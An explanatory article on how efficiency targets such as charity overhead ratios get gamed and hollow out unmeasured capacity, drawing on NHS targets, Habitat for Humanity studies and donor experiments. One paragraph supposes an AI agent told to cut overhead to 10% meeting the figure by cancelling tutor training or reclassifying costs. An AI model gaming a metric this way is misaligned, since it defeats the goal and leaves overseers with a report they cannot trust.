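# Efficiency metrics, AI optimization and the loss of unmeasured organizational capacity

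## What do efficiency metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

An efficiency metric relates what an organization produces to the money, time or staff it uses. Hospitals track the cost of treating a patient, and call centres track the calls a worker answers in an hour. Donors often compare charities by their overhead ratio, which is administrative and fundraising expenses divided by total expenses. These figures are easy to compute and compare, but they omit much of what an organization needs to keep working, such as training and repairs. An organization under pressure to improve its figures can cut those things. Social scientists have written about this problem since at least the 1950s, and it arises again when a manager asks an AI system to improve the figures.

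### Two tutoring charities

Imagine two charities that tutor children who have fallen behind in reading. Each spends $1 million a year. Northside spends 10% of its budget on overhead and $900,000 on tutoring. Eastgate spends 25% on overhead and $750,000 on tutoring. Each charity spends $100,000 of its overhead on accounting, rent and fundraising. Eastgate spends its other $150,000 on training tutors and on a system that tracks each pupil's progress.

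An hour of tutoring costs $30 at either charity, so Northside delivers 30,000 hours a year and Eastgate 25,000. Efficiency is output per unit of resources used, so Northside is more efficient if hours are the output. Effectiveness is how far an organization achieves its purpose, which here is to bring children up to the reading level expected for their age. Britain's *National Audit Act 1983* lists economy, efficiency and effectiveness as separate subjects for the national auditor to examine.

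Suppose a Northside pupil needs 60 hours of tutoring to catch up, so Northside helps 500 children catch up each year at $2,000 each. If training and tracking cut the time at Eastgate to 40 hours, Eastgate helps 625 children catch up at $1,600 each. If they save no time, Eastgate helps only about 417, and a donor who preferred Northside chose well. If Eastgate's pupils need 50 hours, both charities help the same number. Northside's overhead ratio is 10% and Eastgate's is 25% in every case.

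The ratio shows a donor how a charity's accountants divided its spending between categories. It compares one kind of cost with total cost and includes no output, so strictly speaking it does not measure efficiency. The division between categories also depends on judgement. Propel Nonprofits' *Overhead Cost Definitions* (2024) quotes the US tax authority's definition of management and general expenses, which covers the overall running of an organization rather than its programs or fundraising. The guide warns that every nonprofit has to make some estimates, and that the tax definitions do not always agree with those of the body that sets US accounting standards. Eastgate's accountant could argue that training tutors and tracking pupils are part of tutoring. Moving the $150,000 to the program column would cut the ratio from 25% to 10% without changing what children receive.

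Training and tracking are examples of capacity, which means the skills, systems, relationships and reserves that let an organization keep performing and cope with change. A related term, slack, means resources beyond what current demand requires, which are available for surges, repair or learning.

Suppose a large donor announces it will fund only charities with overhead below 15%. Eastgate stops the training, shuts down the tracking system and spends the $150,000 on more tutoring. Its overhead falls to 10% and its tutoring hours rise to 30,000. The tutors it trained last year still teach well, so results may improve at first. At 40 hours a child, Eastgate brings 750 children up to level. As untrained tutors gradually replace the trained ones, the time each child needs rises back to 60 hours. Eastgate then brings only 500 children up to level, fewer than the 625 it managed before the cut.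 Throughout the decline, it reports the same 10% overhead and 30,000 hours. This is hollowing out, a loss of capacity while the reported efficiency figures hold steady or improve.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The overhead ratio in this story began as a proxy metric, a measurable figure used in place of a goal that is hard to measure directly. The donor's announcement made it a target, a metric tied to rewards, funding or instructions. The best-known statement about that change comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made it in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes the speech as a technical one on "Problems of Monetary Management".

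By the early 1970s, central banks had begun to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Oil shocks and a property boom could explain some general disturbance, but not easily that pattern. This led Goodhart to tell a conference that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart meant the remark as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

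The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying social programs, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably got there first. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argued that the more heavily a society relies on a statistic to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" will make that statistic unreliable, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell described the evidence for this as mostly anecdotal. In one example from Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

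The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the audit of British universities and took up a point that Keith Hoskin had made a year earlier. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was only that a regularity will "tend" to collapse. The weaker version fits the evidence better, as a case from English hospitals below suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that the name covers several distinct failures, which a formal theory can separate.

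### Four kinds of capacity that the metrics omit

Managing by targets relies on the assumption that the measured parts of performance can stand for the whole. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares this assumption to synecdoche and examines England's National Health Service (NHS), where the government set targets for some parts of performance and had no usable data on others. Efficiency metrics also have a timing problem. Organizations record the cost of capacity in the year they pay for it, but the benefit may come years later, or only in an emergency, or to somebody outside the organization. This applies to at least four kinds of capacity.

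Maintenance keeps existing systems working. While Eastgate's tracking system ran, it needed software updates and someone to correct wrong entries. If Eastgate had skipped that work for a year, its costs would have fallen immediately, but tutors would have noticed only gradually that the children's records were no longer accurate.

Hospitals, for example, need spare capacity to handle a surge in patients. A hospital that fills 98 of its 100 beds on a normal day has a lower cost per patient than an otherwise identical one that fills 85. If an outbreak brings ten more patients, the first hospital has room for only two of them, while the second has room for all ten.

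Expertise is harder to see, because it fades unless people practise it and teach it to newcomers. In 2002 the UK government introduced a target for emergency departments to admit or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* cites a study in which staff lost opportunities to train on the job because of pressure to meet the target. Departments also referred some work, such as complex suturing, to other specialties, so their own staff stopped practising it. Patients still received the treatment, and the lost practice did not show in the waiting-time figures. According to the review, the target alone cannot explain why emergency medicine has had difficulty recruiting doctors.

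Relationships and trust make up the last kind. Cost per visit does not measure whether patients believe their doctors or doctors believe the ministry. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) argues that health systems adopt tight targets partly because they do not trust professionals to do the right thing unprompted, and that the targets have failed to repair that trust and may have damaged it further. The paper is a commentary and does not measure the damage, and this lack of measurement is part of the difficulty with trust.

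### Three ways a metric can fail

Sometimes a metric never tracked the goal. Manheim observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and gives the example of software, where counting lines of code is easier than judging how well the code performs. The count would be a poor guide even if the programmer were honest and unaware of it. Studies of real charities suggest that the overhead ratio has this defect too. Goodhart's law does not describe this defect because, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the law is about regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data, and a metric with no validity never had such a regularity.

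A valid metric can still fail when people misreport it. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Campbell describes officers who did not record a citizen's complaint, or recorded it only after they had solved the case. The rate rose although the police solved no more crimes. Nobody could easily check this because there was no independent record of the complaints.

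In other cases the reported number is accurate, but people have changed how they work to suit the measure. Campbell points to Soviet factories, which made their largest nails when planners judged output by weight and their smallest when planners counted items. Bevan and Hood mention an English target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that in many cases patients could no longer book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Appointments within 48 hours met the target even when patients would have preferred a later date.

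Misreporting and changed behaviour often occur together under a single target. In the early 1990s, the NHS's purchaser efficiency index judged each local health authority by how much approved activity it bought for each pound. In *Take aim at NHS targets*, John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health think tank, recalls both "straight lying" and "gaming", by which he meant that some authorities concentrated on whichever operations most improved their ratio. The four-hour emergency target also led to both, according to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay that draws on Bevan and Hood's work. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations and moved extra staff to emergency care while the government was measuring, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

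These problems need different remedies. An inspector can find the trolleys by comparing the records with the hallway. If a hospital cancelled operations, its waiting times are still accurate, so the inspector has to check the surgical list to find out what the hospital gave up. Inspection doesn't help if the metric was invalid from the start.

Researchers blur the difference when they use the word "gaming", which has no settled meaning. Bevan and Hood count the neglect of work that no target covers as gaming. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reserve the word for making measured performance look better than it is, and call the neglect of unmeasured work "effort substitution". They looked for both in data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. Emergency waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful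 side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target. Their results show that a target does not always ruin its measure, but they are hard to reconcile with the cancelled operations and the relabelled trolleys. Perhaps such incidents were real but too few or too brief to affect the national figures.

When a hospital reports that it has met its target, an outsider cannot tell from the report how well the hospital is doing. Bevan and Hood point out that it may be doing well in every respect, but it may also have neglected whatever nobody measures, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

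### Why organizations still need proxies

One reason not to measure the goal directly is delay. Eastgate may hope that its pupils will finish school and find work, but its donors have to decide this year whether to renew their grants. Another reason is cost. Testing every child properly requires trained testers, and Eastgate might well have to record their wages as overhead.

Even with time and money, it is hard to attribute an outcome to the organization. Children also learn from teachers and parents, and most read better at ten than at nine whether or not anyone tutors them. A charity needs a comparison group to measure its effect, and Campbell describes how easily such a comparison can go wrong. A university worked over several summers with disadvantaged twelve-year-olds to prepare them for higher education. Researchers then tried to follow these children and a comparison group. The researchers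 had more recent addresses for the participants, who were also more willing to answer questions because they were grateful to the project. As a result, the children they could follow in the two groups were no longer comparable.

Large organizations also need some way to direct people whom nobody can watch all day, and Bevan and Hood regard such indirect control as necessary in any complex system. They note that public managers often welcomed targets, because the alternative was to pursue conflicting and partly unstated objectives and fail whatever they did. Proxies do less harm when people treat them as a reason to investigate. Bevan and Hood, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, describe most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they raise questions instead of giving exact readings.

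Investigation takes time, however, and time is limited. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this problem for scientific publishing. The model divides the work needed to check all incoming claims by the reviewers' capacity to check them. If the result is one or less, reviewers can check everything. At two, they can check half, and they judge the rest by easily checked signals such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. Language models raise the ratio because they make plausible papers easier to write while reviewers' time stays scarce. The model is deliberately simplified, but a donor with 500 grant applications and one assistant faces much the same problem.

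Organizations usually call a metric of this sort a key performance indicator (KPI), and managers use it to judge a worker, a team or an AI system. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. A manager who tells an agent to cut Eastgate's overhead ratio to 10% makes the ratio a target, as the donor did. The agent could cancel the tutors' training or move its cost to another column of the accounts, and the manager would see 10% in either case.

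## Does a low overhead ratio show that a charity works well?

On its own, a low overhead ratio is poor evidence that a charity works well. Researchers have compared the ratio with the number of houses that housing charities build and with attendance at museums and theatres. The charities with the lowest overhead did not do best in either comparison. A very high ratio is more informative, because it is sometimes a sign that a charity exists mainly to pay the people who run it.

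### How US charities report overhead

Researchers usually calculate the overhead ratio by dividing administrative and fundraising expenses by total expenses, but some divide by total revenue. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) uses total expenses because that makes the ratio less volatile and keeps it between 0 and 1. Rating organizations often publish the program expense ratio, which is one minus the overhead ratio.

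The figures come from Form 990, an annual return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Charities must file the full form if they take in at least $200,000 a year or hold at least $500,000 in assets, although churches and some others are exempt. Charities that file it divide each expense among program services, management and general, and fundraising. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) place accounting, human resources, general insurance and board meetings under management and general.

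Many costs belong in more than one column. If an employee spends 40% of their time on fundraising and 60% on managing programs, the charity has to split the salary in the same proportions. The same rule applies to a chief executive who directly supervises a program. If a charity's accounting system does not allocate expenses, the IRS accepts "any reasonable method" as long as the charity documents it.

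Allocating shared costs can change the ratio a great deal. One example in the instructions concerns an organization with $50,000 of true management costs and a $100,000 pool of shared costs. The organization first records all $150,000 under management. It then moves $70,000 of the pool to programs and $10,000 to fundraising, and leaves $15,000 where it was. The last $5,000 went on fundraising events, which charities report in a different part of the form. Suppose this organization also spends $850,000 directly on its programs:

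| | Before allocation | After allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Program services | $850,000 | $920,000 |
| Management and general | $150,000 | $65,000 |
| Fundraising | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $995,000 |
| Overhead ratio | 15% | 7.5% |

This allocation is entirely proper, and it halves the ratio. The way charities account for events also affects the ratio. A charity that raises its money at dinners deducts the catering from the event's income, so that cost never enters the ratio, but a charity that raises the same sum by post has to count its printing and postage as fundraising costs.

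Accounting rules let a charity report part of the cost of a mailed appeal as program spending if the appeal also urges readers to do something useful, such as wear a seatbelt. CharityWatch's *Our Charity Rating Process* explains that its analysts move this cost back to fundraising before they grade a charity, because they doubt that donors think of such letters as charitable work.

Even specialists disagree about what overhead includes. *Changing the nonprofit narrative* (Uchida, 2026), an article from Candid, an organization that publishes data on US nonprofits, uses an animal shelter as an example and counts its vets' salaries as overhead. But under the IRS's rules, the hours a vet spends treating animals are program services.

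### What a normal ratio looks like

Lecy and Searing calculated the overhead ratio for a large IRS sample of nonprofits. In 2007 the median was 14.8% and the mean was 19.8%. The mean was higher because a minority of organizations reported very high overhead, including 2.4% that reported all their spending as overhead. Another 7.7% reported no overhead. The 2.4% and 7.7% figures are approximate, since the paper's yearly counts list 809 of 15,334 organizations as having no overhead, or about 5%. The sample also overrepresents large organizations.

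Size and type of work explain much of the variation in overhead ratios. Nonprofits with revenue below $100,000 often rely on volunteers and report very little overhead. The ratio rises as they hire professional staff, until revenue reaches about $550,000, and then gradually declines. Lecy and Searing also found that human service organizations reported overhead about 11 percentage points lower than arts organizations, after adjusting for size and year. A donor who compares the overhead ratios of a theatre and a homeless shelter may therefore learn nothing about how well either is managed.

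### Overhead and houses built by Habitat for Humanity

Habitat for Humanity builds and repairs homes for low-income buyers through local affiliates across the United States. The affiliates are a good test of the overhead ratio because they do similar work and their output is easy to count. In *Toward a valid approach to nonprofit efficiency measurement*, Coupet and Berrett (2019) compared affiliates' spending with the number of houses they produced, and checked whether those with low overhead produced more houses per dollar.

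Accounts of the study differ on how many affiliates it covered. NC State's press release gives 666, while *Nonprofits that scrimp on overhead aren't necessarily better than those spending more*, the researchers' own summary in The Conversation, gives "nearly 792". A summary by the bank PNC mentions an affiliate that ranked 676th on overhead, which would be impossible with only 666 affiliates, so the larger figure is more likely, at least for the overhead ranking. The smaller one may count only affiliates with complete data.

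Coupet and Berrett measured efficiency in two ways. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) scores each affiliate against the best performers. Suppose three affiliates each spend $1 million and build ten, eight and five houses. The affiliate with ten houses scores 1, and the others score 0.8 and 0.5. Real affiliates use several inputs, such as staff and money, so somebody has to decide how much each input counts. DEA avoids that decision by finding, for each affiliate separately, the weights that give it the highest score:

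score = weighted outputs ÷ weighted inputs

The only condition is that no affiliate may score above 1 under the same weights. If an affiliate scores below 1 even with the weights that suit it best, some other affiliate, or a mixture of others, got more out of similar resources.

Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) begins with a statistical model. The researcher estimates a curve, called the frontier, that shows the most houses an affiliate could be expected to build with given inputs. The model then divides the gap between the frontier and an affiliate's real output into two parts:

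log of output = log of frontier output + luck − inefficiency

Luck, including data errors, can raise or lower output, but inefficiency can only lower it. The results depend on what the researcher assumes about the shape of the curve and the distribution of luck. DEA needs no such assumptions, but it counts bad luck as inefficiency. An affiliate that lost a month to a storm would get a lower DEA score even if its managers did everything right.

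The DEA and SFA rankings were largely similar. The overhead ranking was negatively correlated with both, so affiliates with lower overhead tended to be less efficient. The top affiliate under SFA spent 32% of its budget on overhead, and the top affiliate under DEA spent 36%. Another affiliate spent only 2% on overhead but delivered few homes for the money it spent.

Arithmetic may explain part of this. If an affiliate spends $200,000 on overhead and $800,000 on building eight houses, its overhead ratio is 20% and each house costs $125,000 in total. If its purchasing manager finds cheaper timber the next year, and it builds eight houses for $600,000 with the same overhead, each house costs $100,000 but the overhead ratio rises to 25%. Any charity that cuts the cost of its programs without cutting overhead will look worse by this measure. A charity can also lower its ratio by paying too much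 for timber.

Some of the evidence people quote from this study is weaker than it looks. PNC contrasts the leading SFA affiliate, which provided 382 houses, with the affiliate that had the lowest overhead, which provided two. Those totals mostly reflect the affiliates' size, and a small affiliate could build two houses very cheaply. The agreement between DEA and SFA also adds less support than it seems to, because both methods used the same house counts. Neither could detect whether one affiliate's houses were better built or its buyers were more likely to keep up their mortgage payments.

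The negative correlation may not hold elsewhere either. An earlier version of the research, *Better Measurement of the Efficiency of Nonprofits* (Coupet and Haynie, 2017), applied the same methods to 1,346 housing nonprofits in the southeastern United States. (Haynie is the same researcher as Berrett.) DEA and SFA again agreed, but neither correlated with the overhead ranking. Both versions indicate that low overhead is not a sign of efficiency, but only the Habitat data support the stronger claim that it is a sign of inefficiency.

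People inside these organizations often lack a better measure. For *Exploring Efficiency Metrics in Nonprofits*, Berrett (2025) interviewed 36 leaders of Habitat affiliates, 25 of whom said they measured efficiency. Together they named 34 metrics, but only seven compared an input with an output, such as cost per house. Most of the others counted only an input or only an output, such as volunteer hours or families served. An earlier study of Habitat leaders, *Understanding Nonprofit Leaders' Perceptions of Organizational Efficiency* (Berrett and Sudweeks, 2022), found that more than half misjudged how efficient their own organizations were.

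### Overhead and attendance at arts organizations

If too much overhead wastes money and too little starves an organization, performance should be best somewhere in between. Hala Altamimi and Qiaozhen Liu looked for that point in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, using data on US arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018. According to their summary for The Conversation, the data covered 22,328 organizations, mostly museums and theatres. They used attendance as a proxy for success.

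The statistical model included both the overhead ratio and its square so that the relationship could curve. A positive effect for the ratio and a negative one for its square produce an inverted U, in which attendance rises with overhead and then falls. Attendance peaked at an overhead ratio of about 35%. It was 9% lower for organizations that spent far too little on overhead and 30% lower for those that spent far too much.

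Overspending on overhead may appear three times as damaging as underspending only because overhead can rise further above the 35% peak than it can fall below it. The summary does not define the two extremes, but if the curve is symmetrical around 35% and attendance is 9% lower at zero overhead, it should be about 31% lower at 100% overhead, which is close to the reported loss. On the same assumption, a theatre with 15% overhead would attract only about 3% fewer people than one at the peak. Most nonprofits in Lecy and Searing's sample reported less than 30%, and in that range a donor would learn little about a theatre's attendance from its overhead ratio.

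The location of the peak is also uncertain. In preliminary results that Altamimi and Liu (2019) presented from data ending in 2016, the peak was at 31% for total attendance, 30% for free attendance and 37% for paid attendance. One plausible reason for the gap between free and paid attendance is that selling tickets takes more marketing and administration than offering free admission.

Attendance has some merit as a measure, since a museum that nobody visits is failing at part of its job. But it does not show what visitors learned or whether a play was good, and a theatre can fill its seats by replacing new work with familiar musicals. The pattern also does not prove that overhead brings in visitors, because a theatre whose audience is growing for other reasons may hire more administrators to cope.

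The result is even harder to apply to other kinds of charity. A food bank gets more visitors when local people lose their jobs, so a rise in attendance may be bad news. Altamimi and Liu point out that arts organizations have unusual costs, including marketing, travel for performers and security for museum collections. They decline to recommend 35% as a benchmark, even for the arts.

### More recent studies

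Many nonprofits under pressure to cut costs replace permanent employees with contractors, consultants and temporary staff. Altamimi and Liu's 2026 article, *Relying heavily on contractors can cut attendance by 27% for museums, theaters*, links heavy use of such workers to a large fall in attendance at arts organizations. Form 990 assigns costs to columns by the purpose of the work, so an educator's pay counts as program spending whether the educator is an employee or a contractor. A museum could therefore switch to contractors without changing its overhead ratio.

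VanLaecken's (2025) doctoral thesis at West Virginia University, *Overhead and Nonprofit Impact; Empirical Evidence from the United Way*, analysed Form 990 returns from 2010 to 2022 for local affiliates of United Way, which raises money and distributes it to other charities. Affiliates with higher overhead had higher revenue in the same year, although the gains seemed to diminish. Across all affiliates, higher overhead did not predict revenue in the following year. When VanLaecken grouped the affiliates by assets, revenue and existing overhead, the effect was positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, which fits the idea that both too little and too much overhead can hurt.

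Revenue is a reasonable outcome measure for an organization whose work is raising money, but it doesn't measure whether the money did any good once United Way passed it on. Overhead includes fundraising expenses, so a link between overhead and revenue may only show that affiliates raise more when they spend more on fundraising.

These studies cover housing, the arts and fundraising, and most charities do something else. But *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, an economist's broader review in IZA World of Labor, also finds only a "tenuous connection" between overhead and effectiveness.

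### When the ratio exposes abuse

The best argument for the ratio comes from charities that barely do any charitable work. Lecy and Searing give the example of the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's relatives as on its programs. Spending like this can't be justified as an investment in capacity.

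In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission, all 50 states and the District of Columbia filed a complaint against the Cancer Fund and three related charities. They alleged that the charities had taken more than $187 million from donors and spent most of it on their operators, the operators' families and friends, and fundraisers. According to The Hill's *Cancer charities accused of using donations for cruises, dating sites*, professional fundraisers received 85% or more of every donation.

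The same case shows how a dishonest charity can fake a good ratio. The FTC alleged that the four charities reported more than $223 million in donated goods to disguise their administrative and fundraising costs. They paid steeply discounted prices for many of the items they gave away, then claimed the full retail value. The Los Angeles Times's *Cancer charities' $187 million in donations paid for luxuries and fundraisers* (2015) reports that the Cancer Fund once recorded $2.65 million in expenses for goods that had cost it $314,000, and the difference counted as program spending.

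CharityWatch illustrates the size of this effect with two charities that each spend $80,000 in cash on programs and $20,000 on overhead, and each distribute 100,000 of the same donated pill. One values the pills at $3 each and reports overhead of 5%, while the other values them at 10 cents each and reports 18%. For this reason, CharityWatch generally excludes donated goods from its calculations.

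A high overhead ratio is therefore better evidence than a low one. Charities have many ways to make overhead look small and little reason to make it look large, so a charity that reports 90% overhead probably does spend very little on its programs. In a more recent case, the FTC and several states allege that Women's Cancer Fund collected $18 million between 2017 and 2022 and spent $194,809, about 1%, on financial support for patients. Their evidence includes the charity's own tax filings.

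Even an extreme overhead ratio can be misleading. CharityWatch notes that some charities use one legal entity to raise money and pay overhead, and another to run the programs. The first entity's ratio looks terrible and the second's looks excellent, so an investigator has to combine their accounts before judging the charity.

The ratio is also easy to obtain. Charity Navigator, a large US rating organization, uses Form 990 because the law doesn't require charities to publish any other financial document, and because every charity completes it in the same format. Better measures are much scarcer. *Do Donors Respond to Efficient Nonprofits?* points out that donors can see a charity's overhead ratio but usually cannot observe how efficiently it produces anything. Charity Navigator's *CN Annual Report FY25* (2026) lists scores for 242,179 charities on accountability and finance, but for only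 9,784 on impact and measurement.

### How rating organizations responded

In 2013 Charity Navigator, GuideStar and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance published a joint letter about the "overhead myth", asking donors to stop judging a charity's performance by its overhead ratio. Donors consulted all three organizations to check charities' finances.

Charity Navigator used to set a threshold of 85% for the share of a charity's expenses that went to programs. It lowered the threshold to 70% after evidence showed that higher program spending did not always lead to greater impact. In September 2023, it stopped scoring the administrative and fundraising expense ratios, which it called "outdated" in its explanation.

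However, it kept the program expense ratio, and a 70% threshold for programs is the same as a 30% ceiling on overhead. That ceiling is well above the median overhead of 14.8% in Lecy and Searing's sample, but the best performers in the studies above would exceed it. The two top Habitat affiliates spent 32% and 36% on overhead, and attendance at arts organizations was highest when overhead was about 35%.

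The ratio now counts for less in the overall score. In *Giving with Confidence* (2026), Charity Navigator describes a system of 49 metrics that also covers results, leadership and workplace policies. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* introduced a tool that calculates a program's cost per outcome, including indirect costs. The tool is much closer to what Coupet and Berrett recommended, because it compares spending with what the charity achieved. Charities supply the figures themselves and label each one a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Charity Navigator gives more weight to estimates and measurements than to guesses, and its staff may suggest improvements before a report is published.

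GuideStar is now part of Candid, which Berrett says is moving away from the traditional ratios and offering alternatives. In an article for Candid, Uchida repeats the message of the 2013 letter and advises charities to publish their finances alongside the number of people they served and how those people's lives improved. Uchida argues mainly from examples of what goes wrong when charities neglect staff and computers, and does not discuss when overhead becomes excessive.

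Other raters still use the ratio directly. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance signed the 2013 letter, but its accreditation standards still cover program and fundraising expenses, as its review of *Charity Navigator* (2024) shows. CharityWatch bases its letter grades on the program expense ratio and the cost of raising $100. It adjusts both figures for donated goods and for appeals that charities have booked as education. It calls a charity highly efficient if at least 75% of spending goes to programs and raising $100 costs no more than $25. CharityWatch argues that overhead determines how much of a donation is left for the work the donor wanted to support, but it also advises donors to consider a charity's other qualities.

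## Does pressure to keep overhead low cause charities to underinvest?

Pressure to keep overhead low probably causes at least some charities to underinvest, but researchers have stronger evidence that charities under pressure underreport overhead than that they underspend on it. Experiments show that many individual donors dislike paying for overhead. The evidence that charities respond by neglecting their staff and equipment comes mostly from interviews, nine case studies and a long trend in tax returns.

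### The starvation cycle

In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Gregory and Howard (2009) explain how overhead ratios could fall year after year even if no charity became more efficient. They worked for Bridgespan, a consulting group that advises nonprofits. They studied four national youth charities, interviewed managers and funders, and drew on earlier research. Several later studies, including Altamimi and Liu's, took the same title.

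The starvation cycle begins when funders expect a charity to cost less to run than it does. Managers feel pressure to meet that expectation because they may lose funding if they don't. They cut overhead, or report less of it than they spend, or both. Funders then see low figures across charities, take them as normal, and expect even lower ones.

Suppose ten tutoring charities each spend 25% of their budgets on overhead. One of them reclassifies its director's salary as a program expense and reports 18%. A foundation that compares the ten now has reason to ask the others why their overhead is so high. Some reclassify salaries too, and some lay off a bookkeeper. Eventually the average reported figure falls to 19%, and the foundation makes that its new ceiling. A charity that still accurately reported 25% would look like the worst of the ten. Gregory and Howard heard of a similar case from the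 finance chief of one youth charity, who complained that a peer organization charged 70% of its finance director's time to programs.

Much of the earlier research came from the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, which the Urban Institute and Indiana University ran in the early 2000s. Its researchers analysed more than 250,000 tax returns, collected 1,500 survey responses and studied nine organizations in depth.

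### How donors respond to overhead

In a 2001 survey that Gregory and Howard cite, more than half of American adults said charities should keep overhead at 20% or less. Respondents also ranked overhead and financial transparency above the success of a charity's programs. People do not always give the way they say they do, so experiments with real money are more informative.

In 2014, the journal Science published the best-known experiment, by Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy. Uri Gneezy describes it in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 people who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, and asked for help with a new program that would cost $20,000. The researchers randomly assigned 10,000 people to each of four letters. The control letter contained only the request. The other three added that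 a private donor had already given $10,000. In one, the money was seed money for the project. In another, it would match new donations dollar for dollar. In the last, it would cover all the overhead, so that every new dollar would go to the program.

Kolenda, a website about marketing, lists the totals, and a Psychology Today column gives the response rates. Dividing one by the other gives the average gift:

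| Letter | Share who gave | Total raised | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 3.36% | $8,040 | about $24 |
| Seed money | 4.75% | $13,220 | about $28 |
| Matching grant | 4.41% | $12,210 | about $28 |
| Overhead already paid | 8.55% | $23,120 | about $27 |

The overhead letter raised more money almost entirely because more people donated. The average gift was about the same for all three letters that mentioned the $10,000. KPBS's *San Diego Study Shows How To Double Charitable Giving* correctly reports that people who got the overhead letter gave more often, but the average gifts don't support its claim that they also gave more.

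Jonathan Meer, the economist who wrote the IZA World of Labor review, points out that the foundation could have moved the $10,000 between activities whatever the letter promised, so the donors were responding to a label. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people dislike paying for overhead themselves, but weaker evidence that they avoid charities with high overhead, because the researchers did not vary the amount. FORRT's *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* lists one successful replication of the Science paper, which also contained a laboratory experiment.

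*How High Is Too High?* randomly assigned survey participants to an overhead ratio of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%, and donations to human service charities fell substantially at 35%. The two most efficient Habitat affiliates in Coupet and Berrett's study had ratios close to 35%, so donors like these might well have passed over them.

Meer also describes evidence from a website where teachers ask for money for school projects. Donors were less likely to fund projects to which the site added higher costs, even though these costs were unrelated to the projects' quality. In workplace giving campaigns, people gave less to the same charity in years when its overhead ratio went up.

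*What drives overhead aversion in charity?* (Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva, 2023) complicates this with an experiment in two districts of the Protestant Church in Bavaria, which had about 35,000 adult members. The districts' annual letters asked for donations, mainly to repair church buildings, and some told members about a refund that reduced fundraising costs. One version presented the refund as a gain in efficiency, and another as a way for each donation to do more for the cause. Neither raised the average donation. Strongly committed donors, whom the researchers expected to give at least the suggested amount anyway, gave 21.1% more after the efficiency message. Weakly committed donors became less likely to give after reading that their donation would do more. Cagala and colleagues suggest that altruistic donors may feel less needed when someone else has covered part of the cost.

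Church members have a long relationship with the organization asking for donations, which may explain why they behaved differently from people who got a single letter from a foundation. Even so, several randomized studies show that information about overhead changes what some individuals give. No other part of the cycle has causal evidence of that quality, and this evidence does not cover foundations or government agencies.

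The success of the overhead letter may reinforce the cycle. Some charities ask wealthy supporters to cover their overhead, then tell everyone else that 100% of each donation goes to programs. Gneezy recommends this approach and cites charity: water, where a separate group of private donors pays for overhead. Lecy and Searing call such claims misleading, because these charities spend about as much on overhead as others do. A donor who reads several of these appeals could reasonably conclude that a good charity has no overhead.

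### Caps on indirect costs

Foundations and governments often write a limit into their grants, usually on indirect costs. These are shared costs, such as accounting or buildings, that a charity cannot assign to one project. The four youth charities that Gregory and Howard studied all had government contracts, and every contract limited indirect costs to 15% of the money or less. Bridgespan (2016) described a 15% cap as the practice of most major foundations. Bridgespan's *Improving Indirect Cost Recovery* gives a range of 10% to 20% for most funders. Some countries regulate charities' costs directly. South Korea, for example, caps administration and fundraising costs at 10% of the money a charity raises, according to Meer's review.

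Many of these caps are percentages of direct costs, while the overhead ratio is a percentage of total costs. To convert a rate *r* on direct costs into a share of the whole grant, divide *r* by 1 + *r*:

| Rate on direct costs | Paid on top of $100,000 of direct costs | Share of the whole grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | 9.1% |
| 15% | $15,000 | 13.0% |
| 20% | $20,000 | 16.7% |
| 50% | $50,000 | 33.3% |
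| 65% | $65,000 | 39.4% |

Eastgate, the imaginary charity that trains its tutors, has 25% overhead, so every $100,000 of tutoring comes with about $33,000 of overhead. A funder with a 15% cap pays $15,000 of that, and Eastgate has to raise the other $18,000 from unrestricted gifts.

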